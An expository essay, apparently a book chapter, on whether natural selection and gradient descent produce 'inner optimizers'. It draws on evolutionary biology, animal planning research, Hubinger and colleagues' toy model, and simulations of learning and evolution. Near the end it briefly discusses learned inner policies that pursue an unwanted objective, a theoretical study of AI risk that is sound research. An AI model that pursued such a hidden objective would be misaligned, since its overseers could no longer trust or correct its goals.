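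In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch (2017) accepts much of the criticism of Hamilton's rule. In its most general form, the rule divides a change that has already occurred into two statistical components. It doesn't predict the change, just as a state-by-state count doesn't predict the result of an American presidential election. Birch still finds the rule useful for classifying explanations. If a trait reduces its bearer's own reproduction and spreads anyway, either relatives benefit or something other than selection is causing the spread.

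Another problem with inclusive fitness is that it assumes the effects of different individuals' actions add up, so that each offspring can be credited to somebody. If two hunters together catch more than twice as much as one would alone, it is unclear who should get credit for the surplus. Alarm calls cause a similar difficulty, because an animal that calls reveals its position to predators and may then benefit less from the calls of others.

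The usual defence is that evolution mostly works through small changes. If a mutation raises the probability of calling by 0.01, its direct effects on the caller and its neighbours are proportional to 0.01, but the troublesome interaction between two such mutants is proportional to 0.01², or 0.0001, which is small enough to ignore. Fisher argued that small changes are the most likely to help, just as a small turn of a microscope's knob has nearly a 50% chance of improving the focus while a large turn will probably overshoot. Motoo Kimura objected that mutations with small effects are also the most likely to disappear through genetic drift.

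Defenders of inclusive fitness also argue that it is under the individual's control. Critics recommend counting offspring instead, which predicts gene frequencies in more models. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, reply that an organism cannot adjust its neighbours' genes, so it could not appear designed to maximize a total that depends on them. Gardner makes the same argument, as does West in his paper with Wild. West and Wild were answering Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions, who had proposed counting all of an individual's own offspring, including those due to help from others.

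Birch compromises by treating inclusive fitness as a standard for improvement. When a complex social trait evolves by small steps, the mutations that spread raise the bearer's inclusive fitness, even if some of them leave it with fewer offspring. This position does not imply that evolution usually produces improvement, let alone an optimum. It is the most defensible of these positions, and it is enough to explain how selection could build an eye or a brain.

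### When talk of goals is warranted

Biologists sometimes speak of an organism as an agent with a goal, and sometimes of natural selection as the agent, a Mother Nature who chooses among variants. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha thinks that treating an organism as an agent can be justified if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits all contribute to a single overall goal. He is more sceptical of treating natural selection as one.

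Natural selection can favor conflicting traits within a single body. A gene that gets into more than half of a male's sperm can spread even if it makes him less fertile. Grafen's proofs rule this out by assuming fair inheritance. Under that assumption, the quantity to maximize is the same for every trait, so the liver, heart and brain should work together as if for a common goal. The quantity differs between genes with different patterns of inheritance, such as those on the Y chromosome.

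A goal of this kind does not require perfection. Gardner borrows the theologian William Paley's example of a broken watch, which is still evidently for telling the time. The organism also does not need to have the goal in mind. A plant's leaves can be for catching light even though the plant plans nothing.

### An optimizer without a stored objective

Natural selection does not meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer, which requires an objective explicitly represented within the system. Living organisms are the candidates, and differences in their reproduction determine what the next generation is like. But a population contains no record of what counts as success and no mechanism that reads one. Biologists calculate fitness afterwards or predict it with a model. Hubinger and colleagues hold that human brains store an objective and search by it, so in their main biological example only the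 inner optimizer meets their definition.

A weaker definition, which includes natural selection, requires only that a process try many candidates and tend to keep those that do well by some criterion. An observer may supply the criterion, but observers can always invent one to fit the result, as with the bottle cap. Inclusive fitness is a better criterion because biologists can use it to predict behaviour they have not yet observed, such as how animals divide resources between sons and daughters. Flint's definition, based on convergence to a target, would also include populations that return to a well-adapted state after a disturbance.

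The weaker definition makes the comparison with gradient descent less exact. Anyone with the code can calculate a neural network's loss for any setting of the weights, but a biologist first has to choose a measure of fitness. A sterile worker ant has zero fitness if we count offspring, but may have high inclusive fitness. The choice of measure also affects any claim about how far human goals have departed from what evolution optimizes.

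The loss can go up during training, just as average fitness can go down. In the earlier example with a single weight and a loss of (*w* − 3)², a step 1.5 times the size of the slope would move *w* from 1 to 7 and raise the loss from 4 to 16. The scoring rule would stay the same, so the step would clearly be a mistake. When selfishness spreads and average fitness falls, there is no such rule by which the change counts as a mistake, since each selfish individual left more offspring than its selfless neighbours.

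## Organisms that learn and plan

A seedling bends towards light because a growth hormone collects on the shaded side of its stem and makes the cells there lengthen faster. Natural selection tuned this response over many generations, and the seedling does not consider alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues describe plants as merely implementing heuristics that evolution selected in advance.

Much animal behaviour is no different. A greylag goose that sees an egg outside its nest stretches out its neck and rolls the egg back with its bill. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, the goose still completes the movement. Having a brain is therefore not enough to make an animal an inner optimizer. Animals that compare courses of action before taking one are better candidates.

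Hubinger and colleagues place humans in this group and point out that humans do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. But new behavior alone doesn't show planning, since a moth circling a streetlamp is also doing something new and isn't considered a planner. Experiments that separate planning from well-tuned habit provide better evidence.

### Campbell, Skinner and Dennett

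Psychologists and philosophers described nested selection long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, explains that in his framework the lowest-level processes generate trials without foresight, and selection then eliminates the bad trials. What survives can act as a "vicarious selector", stored knowledge that rejects a new trial before the environment does. Selectors can be nested, because a selector can itself vary and undergo selection.

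Suppose an animal finds rocks by bumping into them. An animal with eyes can avoid a rock it has never touched, and one that remembers the rock can avoid it in the dark. Each step replaces a risky trial with a safer one, but collisions remain the test of whether the eyes and memory work. Campbell called this approach to knowledge "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he refused to be called its founder because he thought the idea had been appearing for a century or more.

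The word "blind" in Campbell's theory is disputed. A strong chess player, for example, mostly considers good moves, so her trials are hardly blind. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, wrote that the dispute over the theory was still unresolved after more than half a century, perhaps because neither side had defined creativity or blindness. He proposed describing each idea by how likely it was to come up, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. Whether a system is an optimizer does not depend on this dispute, because a planner that considers only promising candidates still searches if it compares them.

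B. F. Skinner's "Selection by Consequences" (1981) distinguishes three kinds of selection: natural selection, reinforcement during an individual's life, and the evolution of cultures. When a rat happens to press a lever and food follows, the rat presses more often. Consequences select its actions much as they select inherited traits, and Skinner thought behaviour could therefore be explained without purposes inside the animal. On his account, evolution produced a learning process, which produces habits. The learning process is a search that tries actions in the world one after another. A finished habit is a heuristic that the rat follows without comparing alternatives.

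In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett describes four kinds of creatures, each more capable than the last. "Darwinian" creatures have fixed responses, and those with bad ones die. "Skinnerian" creatures try various actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards, which works well unless an early mistake kills them. "Popperian" creatures plan by first trying out actions on an inner model of the world. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this lets our hypotheses die in our stead. "Gregorian" creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use thinking tools from their culture, such as words.

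An individual can belong on several rungs at once. People blink by reflex, drive to work by habit and plan their holidays. Gwern.net's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that evolution produced these abilities but plays no role at "runtime", when a person is using them.

### Rats that learned a maze without reward

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment in which hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on. Until then, the third group took nearly as many wrong turns as the group that never found food. On the twelfth day, after a single meal in the maze, they did about as well as the rats that had found food every day.

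The rats must have learned something about the layout while wandering through it without reward, because one meal could hardly have taught them so many correct turns if reward only strengthened the actions that led to it. Psychologists call this latent learning. Tolman discussed such results in "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), which many readers take as a break with behaviourism, the school that avoided explaining behaviour by inner representations. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that these readers are reading later psychology into the article.

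Latent learning shows that the rats had stored knowledge, but not how they used it. A rat might imagine several routes and compare them. Or it might have stored, for each turn, a prediction of where it would probably end up. It could then favour turns that tend to lead to the food without imagining any route. This second method adapts immediately when the food moves, but not when someone blocks a corridor, because that makes the stored predictions wrong.

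Another kind of experiment changes the value of the reward. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, let it eat its fill of that food elsewhere, and then return it to the lever, which no longer delivers food. A rat acting from habit keeps pressing, while a rat that takes the outcome into account presses less. Rats often press less if their training was moderate but keep pressing if it was long, so the same species can act either way.

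### Habit and planning in people

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a gambling task to separate habit from planning. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In each round, they first chose one of two symbols. Each symbol led to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's 30% of the time. On the second screen, they chose between two options, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying money.

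Suppose symbol A usually leads to a pink screen and symbol B to a blue one. A player chooses A, lands on the blue screen by chance and wins. A player acting from habit would tend to choose A again, because a win followed it. A planner would become more likely to switch to B, because the blue screen now looks better and B leads there more often. If the win raises the planner's estimate of the blue screen's value by 10 cents, the value of A rises by 0.3 × 10 = 3 cents, because A leads there 30% of the time, and the value of B rises by 0.7 × 10 = 7 cents, because B leads there 70% of the time.

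Daw and colleagues found both patterns. Reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but the effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen, as planning predicts. The estimated effect of habit was positive for 14 of the 17 players, and that of planning for 10. When they fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each player's choices, the median weight was 61% for habit and 39% for planning. They also scanned the players' brains and found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers associate with habit learning, reflected both habit and planning.

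The 61% may be misleading. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) found that people given more detailed instructions planned most of the time and showed little or no sign of simple habit. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they explain that they had set out to study habits with a similar task, but their first results fitted neither habit nor planning. They suspected that participants had misunderstood the task, so they replaced its abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about physical causes and effects. The evidence of habit then disappeared. Their simulations showed that someone who plans but misunderstands the task can appear to mix planning with habit.

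People have habits, but this task may be a poor measure of how much they rely on them. Using another two-stage task, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) found in *When models matter* that the demands of the environment guide how people combine the two strategies.

A player whose choices look perfectly planned might be following a rule such as "if you win on the unusual screen, switch symbols". Like a table of minimax's stored answers, this rule would produce the same first choices as planning, without the player comparing options at the time. Researchers have to record a brain's activity to see whether it represents possible actions before choosing one.

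### Paths in the rat hippocampus

The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, contains neurons called place cells, each most active when the animal is in particular places. By recording many of them at once, researchers can work out which location their activity represents. When a rat pauses, its place cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through places where the rat is not. Researchers call this replay, although the rat may never have taken that path.

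Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, tested whether such sequences could help with planning. They recorded up to 250 neurons at a time in each of four rats, which searched for liquid chocolate in a two-metre-wide square arena with 36 wells. The chocolate alternated between an unpredictable well and a "home" well that changed each day. For the first 19 trials of each day, every trip home began at a different well, so the rats could not repeat a route. They still reached home faster and by shorter paths than they reached the unpredictable wells.

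Pfeiffer and Foster analysed 2,028 sequences, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. When a rat was away from home, more sequences ended at the home well than at any other. The sequences matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences matched the path there and represented home less.

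This is good evidence that the hippocampus can represent a route before the rat takes it, but weaker evidence that the rat compares routes, because another part of the brain might already have made the choice. In a commentary on the experiment, Schmidt and Redish stressed that the hippocampus is only part of a larger network and that human planning also involves the prefrontal cortex.

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, which studied four rats in an eight-armed maze. Only one arm at a time gave a large reward. After the rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the reward moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search again. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a central port for 2 to 20 seconds, which left plenty of time to plan.

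The replays before a choice mostly showed places other than where the rat was going. During searches, about 20% of the replays of other parts of the maze showed the arm that had held the previous reward, compared with 12.5% for an arm picked at random. The arm the rat was about to choose appeared slightly more often than chance in only two of the four rats. Replays of that arm were no rarer before mistakes than before correct choices, and in two rats they were more common before mistakes. A statistical model that used the replays to distinguish correct choices from mistakes did little better than guessing. Replaying the old reward arm did not make a rat more or less likely to visit it.

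Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay helps preserve memories, especially of places that have often been rewarding or that the rat has not visited recently. They suggested that Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had replayed paths to the home well because it had repeatedly given them chocolate. In the eight-armed maze, replay of the current reward arm became consistently more common only after the rat had received at least five rewards there.

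This doesn't easily explain why the sequences in the 2013 experiment also matched paths to places other than home. Planning may simply have been less useful in the eight-armed maze. A rat at its centre only has to remember which arm to enter, whereas Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to find their way home from a new place each time.

### Later work on replay

Experiments with people give some support to the idea that replay depends on how useful planning is. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning was more beneficial. After people learned the result of a choice, replay favoured paths they had recently visited less often, which suggests that it was preserving memories.

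Recent recordings also support a link between place-cell activity and upcoming journeys. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports that place-cell sequences in the three seconds before animals left their starting wells differed according to where the animals were about to go. Most earlier experiments used a fixed goal, or goals reached by different routes, which made it hard to isolate the effect of the goal.

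Other results are less favourable. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, rats ran through a maze in which some arms gave shocks. Most replays occurred at the main reward site between trials and favoured neither the safe arms nor the shock arms. Twice, one rat replayed a path up a shock arm and then a path up the safe arm, as if comparing them, but the experimenters had left it no choice on those trials.

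Another problem is that all these recordings are correlational. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can follow new routes to a fixed goal without a working hippocampus. Pfeiffer and Foster moved the goal every day, so their task might still have required the hippocampus, but evidently not every new route does.

The review *The hippocampus as a generative model* considers another possibility, that replay trains an internal model of the world and so improves later behaviour without determining the next choice. Replay would then be closer to training than to planning. This seems the best explanation for many replays in the eight-armed maze, though not for all the evidence from people and the open arena.

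### Applying the three tests

People pass all three tests at least some of the time. Someone choosing a holiday can list several destinations, say what matters to them and change the choice when one becomes too expensive. The gambling experiments add evidence that does not depend on what people say about their own choices. When Hare and Feher da Silva corrected people's understanding of the task, their choices changed as one would expect if they were using that understanding to choose.

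Rats are a harder case. There is fairly strong evidence that they pass the first test, representing candidates. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, another review, concludes that the rat hippocampus regularly represents alternatives to what the animal is experiencing. On the second test, the lever experiments show that rats can take account of how much they currently want an outcome, but the recordings do not show a comparison between two outcomes. The third test, whether the comparison decides the action, is the least certain, since Gillespie and colleagues found that replay and choice were largely unrelated. Rats probably plan in some situations, but a replay is not necessarily a plan.

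The tests apply more to particular behaviours than to species. A person who drives to the office out of habit on a day off is not planning that route. The person can still plan, though, and evolution produced that capacity.

### Selection among antibody-producing cells

Evolution also produced a search process that doesn't need a brain. When a virus infects the body, a few of the body's B cells, a type of white blood cell, happen to carry antibodies that stick to the virus. These cells multiply in the lymph nodes, where their antibody genes mutate at roughly a million times the normal rate. On average, each division produces about one change in the part of the genes that determines what the antibody binds.

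The altered cells then compete. Other cells in the lymph node hold pieces of the virus on their surfaces, and B cells with tighter-binding antibodies can pull off more of them. The B cells show fragments of these pieces to helper T cells, which signal the B cells showing the most fragments to survive and divide again. B cells that receive too little help die. Many survivors go through further rounds of mutation and selection, and after a few weeks the body's antibodies may bind many times more tightly than the first ones. Immunologists call this process affinity maturation.

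Like planning, affinity maturation generates alternatives and finds a good one within a single lifetime. It can do this even for problems an animal's ancestors never faced, such as making antibodies against synthetic chemicals. A round that kept one cell in four would supply 2 bits of optimization.

But the body has to build every candidate as a living cell and test it on real pieces of the virus. Nothing in the body represents these cells or predicts how well they would bind. Competition between them determines which antibodies the body makes, but no part of the body stores a scoring rule and applies it to the candidates. Like natural selection, affinity maturation therefore meets the weaker definition of an optimizer but not the 2019 one. In Dennett's terms, it is a Darwinian process inside an animal that may also be Popperian. It cannot begin until the body encounters a virus or vaccine,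 whereas a planner can compare responses to an event before it happens.

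## Why an outer search would produce an inner one

Plants survive without planning, and a table of stored moves plays noughts and crosses as well as minimax does. An outer search will therefore produce an inner optimizer only if searching does something that tuned heuristics do badly or less efficiently. Hubinger and colleagues think that searching copes especially well with variety. Heuristics have to work in whatever situation the system meets, whereas an inner optimizer only has to find a good action for the situation it is in. They put this idea into a small mathematical model, which they describe as a toy with many questionable assumptions.

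### Dividing the work between two optimizers

Suppose an outer optimizer can supply *P* bits of optimization, each of which halves the remaining set of candidates. It has to prepare a system for *N* situations that each require a completely different policy, or way of acting. If the system consists only of heuristics, the outer optimizer has to divide its bits among the situations, so each situation gets *P*/*N* bits.

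The outer optimizer can instead spend some of its bits on finding an inner optimizer. Let *x* be the number of bits that the inner optimizer supplies whenever it runs, and let *f*(*x*) be the number of bits it costs to find. The rest of the budget, *P* − *f*(*x*), still goes into tuning. Each situation then receives a total of

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits. The last term is not divided by *N* because the inner optimizer can apply its full strength to every situation it meets. The model assumes that training arrives at the value of *x* that makes this total as large as possible, as long as *f*(*x*) is no greater than *P*.

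Suppose, with invented numbers, that *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², so that each extra bit of inner search takes more bits than the one before. With 20 situations and no inner optimizer, each situation gets 500 bits. An inner optimizer with *x* = 10 uses 100 bits, so each situation loses 5 bits of tuning and gains 10 bits of search, for a total of 505. With *x* = 20, it would use 400 bits, and each situation would lose 20 bits of tuning and gain 20 bits of search, leaving the total at 500.

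With 200 situations, heuristics alone provide only 50 bits each. The best inner optimizer now has *x* = 100. It uses the entire budget, leaving nothing for tuning, but doubles the total to 100 bits per situation.

| Situations (*N*) | Heuristics only | Best *x* | Tuning left per situation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 |
| 20 | 500 | 10 | 495 | 505 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
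| 2,000 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Up to *N* = 200, the best *x* is *N*/2, where the slope of the total, 1 − 2*x*/*N*, reaches zero. Beyond that point, the outer optimizer lacks the resources to produce a stronger inner one. In practice, the computing power available when the system runs also limits *x*.

Hubinger and colleagues used the model to explain why plants behave so simply. Evolution had to spread its optimization over a huge range of conditions, so no single response could be very elaborate. They expected most neural networks of 2019 to consist of heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. The best programs for chess, Go and shogi did search during play, but only because engineers had written the search procedure by hand.

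### Doubts about the assumptions

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. Suppose the 200 situations fall into 20 families of ten, and one policy works for a whole family. Tuning for a family then helps in ten situations at once, so the effective *N* is 20, and the best inner optimizer supplies 10 bits instead of 100. Real tasks often overlap like this. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the version of the argument posted online in 2019, pointed out that GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* itself calls *N* "somewhat vague", since an environment can be divided into situations in several ways.

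The model also assumes that the effort needed to find an inner optimizer doesn't depend on *N*, on the grounds that search is a general method that looks much the same everywhere. Another commenter replied that good search depends on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way streets is hard in general but easy if the network has no loops, so a search procedure that exploits the absence of loops is far better wherever it applies. A coauthor of the paper agreed that the effort depends somewhat on the environment, but still expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they require.

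The numbers depend heavily on this. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of situations, so that *f*(*x*) = *Nx*²/20, nothing changes at *N* = 20, but at *N* = 200 the best *x* is still 10 and the total rises only from 50 to 55.

Adding the bits from tuning to the bits from the inner search assumes that they never overlap. Suppose tuning has ruled out every route that starts with a left turn, which is half of 1,024 possible routes. If the inner search then uses its first halving to rule out the same routes, the two halvings together are worth only one bit. The sum can also be too low, because a tuned estimate of which moves are promising can make a search much more effective.

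It isn't obvious how to count the bits that gradient descent supplies. One reader of the post asked how many times gradient descent halves the space of possible networks. Another suggested applying Yudkowsky's measure to the share of weight settings that give a loss at least as low as the one achieved, but that share would be very hard to calculate for a large network. The model makes it plausible that variety favours inner search, other things being equal, but it cannot predict how much variety a particular network would need.

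### A game without useful heuristics

A more basic objection is that heuristics may be enough, however varied the task. One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* expected that a network with enough capacity and training could play chess well using a very large collection of learned heuristics. The commenter also suspected that if a network did perform something like a tree search, a larger network trained in the same way might not.

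Another participant in the discussion invented a game to show that this cannot be true of every task. Two players start with an empty string. On each turn, a player adds either "A" or "B" to the end, and a computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 binary digits, and changing a single letter changes the digits unpredictably. The first player wins if the string begins with a 1 after ten turns.

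There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to play this game. The hash function destroys any pattern, so no rule of thumb gives a good first move, and a player has to calculate where the moves lead. A large enough table could store the answers for a game that always starts from the empty string, but not for a one-player version that starts from a random string every time.

The first commenter accepted the example but had meant the claim only for "realistic" tasks, which they did not know how to define. The game proves that some tasks require search, but not that the tasks people train networks on do. Most of those have far more structure than a hash function.

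Search works well in an unfamiliar situation only if the system can tell what its options are, predict what they will lead to and judge how good the results would be. A chess engine gets the rules from its programmers, so its predictions about the board are always right. A network that learned to plan would usually have to learn the rules as well, and mistakes about them would make its search less reliable.

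### Short programs and fast programs

An inner optimizer can also be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has to output a path through one long maze. Suppose the correct path has 10,000 junctions with two ways to go at each, and the turns follow no pattern. A list of the turns takes 10,000 bits, while a program that explores any maze until it finds the exit might take 2,000. An outer optimizer that favours short descriptions could therefore produce a program that solves every maze, even though training included only one. For a maze with 100 junctions, the list would be shorter than the program, at 100 bits.

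Compression helps only when one rule or procedure can cover many cases. A chess program can apply one search procedure to an enormous number of positions, but a network trained to attach random labels to random images has no general rule to learn.

The disadvantage of a search program is its running time. The maze solver may explore thousands of dead ends, while the list gives each turn immediately. Two players can fill a noughts-and-crosses board in 9! = 362,880 orders. Many games end early, but a plain minimax program still has to work through a great many of them before its first move, while the table of stored moves needs one look-up. If the outer optimizer penalizes slow programs, it will tend to do the calculations in advance and store the results.

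Neural networks are under both kinds of pressure. They have a limited number of weights, training methods often penalize large weights, and networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even without such a penalty, all of which favours compact solutions. But a network with a fixed number of layers has only that many steps to produce an answer. Recurrent networks, which pass information from one time step to the next, can calculate for longer, so Hubinger and colleagues expected them to be more likely to contain a search. They also suggested that engineers could reduce the pressure to learn a search by building one in by hand, since a learned search would then add less.

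Based on the effect of speed, "Risks from Learned Optimization" makes the "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be an inner optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates with no loops, so signals pass through it once. A short program can repeat an instruction a million times, but a circuit needs separate gates for each repetition. Its size therefore reflects the total amount of work it does, and its depth reflects how long the work takes. Paul Christiano had asked a similar question about "daemons" a year earlier.

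Taken literally, the conjecture seems too strong. Suppose the problem is to read the lengths of the roads on two routes and output the shorter route. Even the smallest circuit would probably have to compare the two totals, and that comparison would decide the answer. This is a trivial optimizer, and the conjecture is more interesting for systems that might pursue an unwanted objective. But Hubinger argued later in 2019 that speed is no general protection against those either. For some tasks, the fastest program may itself have to train a good policy while it runs, just as engineers train networks today, and that policy could have the wrong objective.

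### Useful but hard to reach

An inner optimizer may never appear even if it is the best solution to a task. Gradient descent and natural selection both make small changes, so they can reach a solution only through a series of intermediate systems whose performance mostly improves. Hubinger and colleagues call such a solution "reachable". They suspected that search algorithms would be hard to reach, because a large part of the algorithm, such as both the code that lists possible moves and the code that scores them, may have to be in place before it does any good.

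A small change to the model shows the difficulty. Suppose the first 2,000 bits spent on an inner optimizer only assemble its basic parts, and search begins to help after that. With *N* = 200, heuristics alone still give 50 bits per situation. Moving 1,000 bits from tuning to the unfinished search lowers this to 45, and moving 2,000 lowers it to 40. Moving more could raise it to about 89, but an outer optimizer that accepts only improvements would reject the first move because it makes the result worse.

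Real training can cross some such dips, and there may be ways around them. A program that looks one move ahead can be better than one that doesn't look ahead, and looking two moves ahead can be better still, so a deep search might develop from a shallow one. Larger networks and more flexible designs can represent more algorithms, which makes it more likely that such a path exists.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training a system to predict human behaviour could also produce an inner optimizer. People plan, so a system that predicts them well may need machinery for reasoning about plans, and it might use the same machinery to make its own. One reader doubted that being able to reason about a process means being able to carry it out, because a system that understands photosynthesis cannot photosynthesize. Arithmetic is a closer comparison, although the ability to reason about arithmetic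 in general may still differ from the ability to do a particular sum. One co-author called the argument "pretty speculative", and thought it most plausible for distinctly human tasks such as judging court cases or writing fiction.

### Twenty genes and a thousand guesses

A simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) shows how an inner search can create a path for the outer one. It models an organism whose brain has 20 possible connections and is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations, and because 19 correct settings give no more benefit than none, selection cannot favor combinations that are nearly right. Hinton and Nowlan compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack.

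They then gave the organisms a way to learn. Each of the 20 genes comes in three forms. A "1" sets its connection correctly from birth, a "0" sets it incorrectly, and a "?" leaves it as a switch the organism can set. During its life, the organism tries up to 1,000 random combinations of switch settings and stops if it finds the correct one. Offspring inherit their parents' genes, including the question marks, but nothing the parents learned.

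Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the fitness formula. An organism that finds the correct setting on guess number *g* has fitness

1 + 19 × (1 − *g*/1,000)

and the chance that it becomes a parent is proportional to this number. An organism born with all 20 connections correct has a fitness of 20. One that never finds the correct setting has a fitness of 1, and so does any organism with even one "0", because it cannot succeed however long it guesses.

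With *q* switches, each guess has a 1 in 2^*q* chance of being right. The formula then gives these averages for organisms whose other genes are all correct:

| Genes correct from birth | Switches left to guessing | Average fitness with learning | Fitness without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 19 | 1 | 19.96 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 19.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.3 | 1 |
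| 0 | 20 | 1.01 | 1 |

Learning turns a single spike in an otherwise flat fitness landscape into the top of a slope, where each additional correct gene makes success faster or more likely. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes this as giving value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could guide evolution in this way.

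The simulation started with 1,000 organisms. Each gene had a one-half chance of being "?" and a one-quarter chance each of being "1" or "0". The chance that none of an organism's 20 genes was "0" is 0.75²⁰, so only about three of the first thousand organisms could succeed. Their descendants soon took over the population. Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem.

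Fontanari and Santos objected that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. Many question marks remained in the population, whereas the Baldwin effect requires that the learned behaviour eventually becomes innate. They reran the simulation many times, stopping each run when every organism had the same genes or the correct combination could no longer take over. With learning, it took over in about 17% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimated the chance without learning at roughly one in ten million. They also found that Hinton and Nowlan were wrong to think mating would keep breaking up the winning combination if it arose by chance. The combination spreads quickly once it appears, so the difficulty is in producing it in the first place.

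Learning can also slow this process down. As the table shows, an organism with five switches is almost as fit as one with none, so there is little pressure to replace the last few question marks. The correct genes were most likely to take over when organisms had about 2⁸ = 256 guesses rather than 1,000. If half the genes in the first generation were "1" and hardly any were "?", learning reduced the chance of success.

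The correct setting never changes in this simulation, so there is only one situation, and the *P*, *N*, *x* model would predict almost no inner search. Selection favoured inner search anyway because it made a solution reachable. In the successful runs, the inner search then disappeared as evolution fixed the answer in the genes. An inner search can therefore be a temporary stage on the way to a heuristic.

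Hinton and Nowlan built nearly all of the learning into their simulation. They supplied the guessing procedure and the limit on guesses, and they note that the organism must be able to recognize the correct setting when it finds it. Evolution determined only which connections were left to guessing. The simulation is good evidence that selection can favour an inner search that is already available, but it doesn't show evolution producing one. They also thought the effect would matter little if small genetic changes already brought steady gains in fitness.

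### Evolving the learning procedure

In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) left more to evolution and tested the role of variety directly. He used very simple neural networks with random starting weights. An organism's genes encoded a formula for changing the weights, not the weights themselves. After every example, the formula changed each weight based on its current value, the input, the network's output and the correct answer. The formula had ten coefficients and a scale factor, written as 35 binary digits. Chalmers scored each formula by how well networks performed after using it to learn a set of tasks, and bred the better formulas for 1,000 generations.

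The best formulas evolved on 20 tasks averaged 92.3% on those tasks and 91.9% on ten new ones. With only one task, they scored 89.7% on it and 53% on new tasks, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Using about ten tasks closed most of the gap. Variety favoured a general learning procedure over a specialized one, as Hubinger and colleagues' model predicts. But these tasks shared so much structure that a single formula worked for all of them, which contradicts the model's assumption that every situation needs its own policy.

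In about a fifth of similar runs, evolution rediscovered the delta rule, which engineers already used. The rule changes each weight in proportion to its input multiplied by the output error. Chalmers admitted that his formula's ability to express this rule was "not entirely coincidental". He had chosen the form of the formula and the information it could use, and he gave the networks the correct answers. The genes in his simulation also had no way to store a ready-made solution to a task. Evolution supplied the coefficients that made the formula work as a learning method.

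In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2021) used recurrent networks of 70 neurons. In each trial, a network received two signals one after the other, each either 0 or 1, and had to answer 0 or 1. There are 16 rules for turning two signals into an answer. Miconi evolved the networks on 14 of them and set aside the other two, "are the two signals the same?" and its opposite.

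Each network had a lifetime of 400 trials with a single rule, which it had to work out from rewards. Miconi scored it only on its errors in the last 100 trials. In every generation, he tested 500 randomly altered copies of the current network and moved that network's settings in the direction of the more successful changes. This outer search is closer to gradient descent than to breeding, because it uses the copies to estimate a slope.

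After 1,000 generations, the networks could learn the "same or different" rule during their lifetimes, although they had never encountered it during evolution. Networks from the first generation, which had random connections, learned very little. When Miconi prevented the connections from changing during a lifetime, evolution failed even on the rules used during evolution, so the networks needed both evolution and lifetime learning.

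Miconi wrote the rule that changes the connections. At random moments, a neuron's activity is nudged slightly. When the reward arrives, the rule adjusts each connection according to its recent input, the nudge and the reward. He notes that this is largely equivalent to REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. He also calculated the reward himself and fed it to the network. Evolution set each connection's starting strength and how readily it could change, and without those settings the networks did not learn the tasks using the built-in rule. Miconi concedes that with such simple signals the networks were arguably "learning to memorize" more than learning to learn.

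## Why human goals differ from genetic fitness

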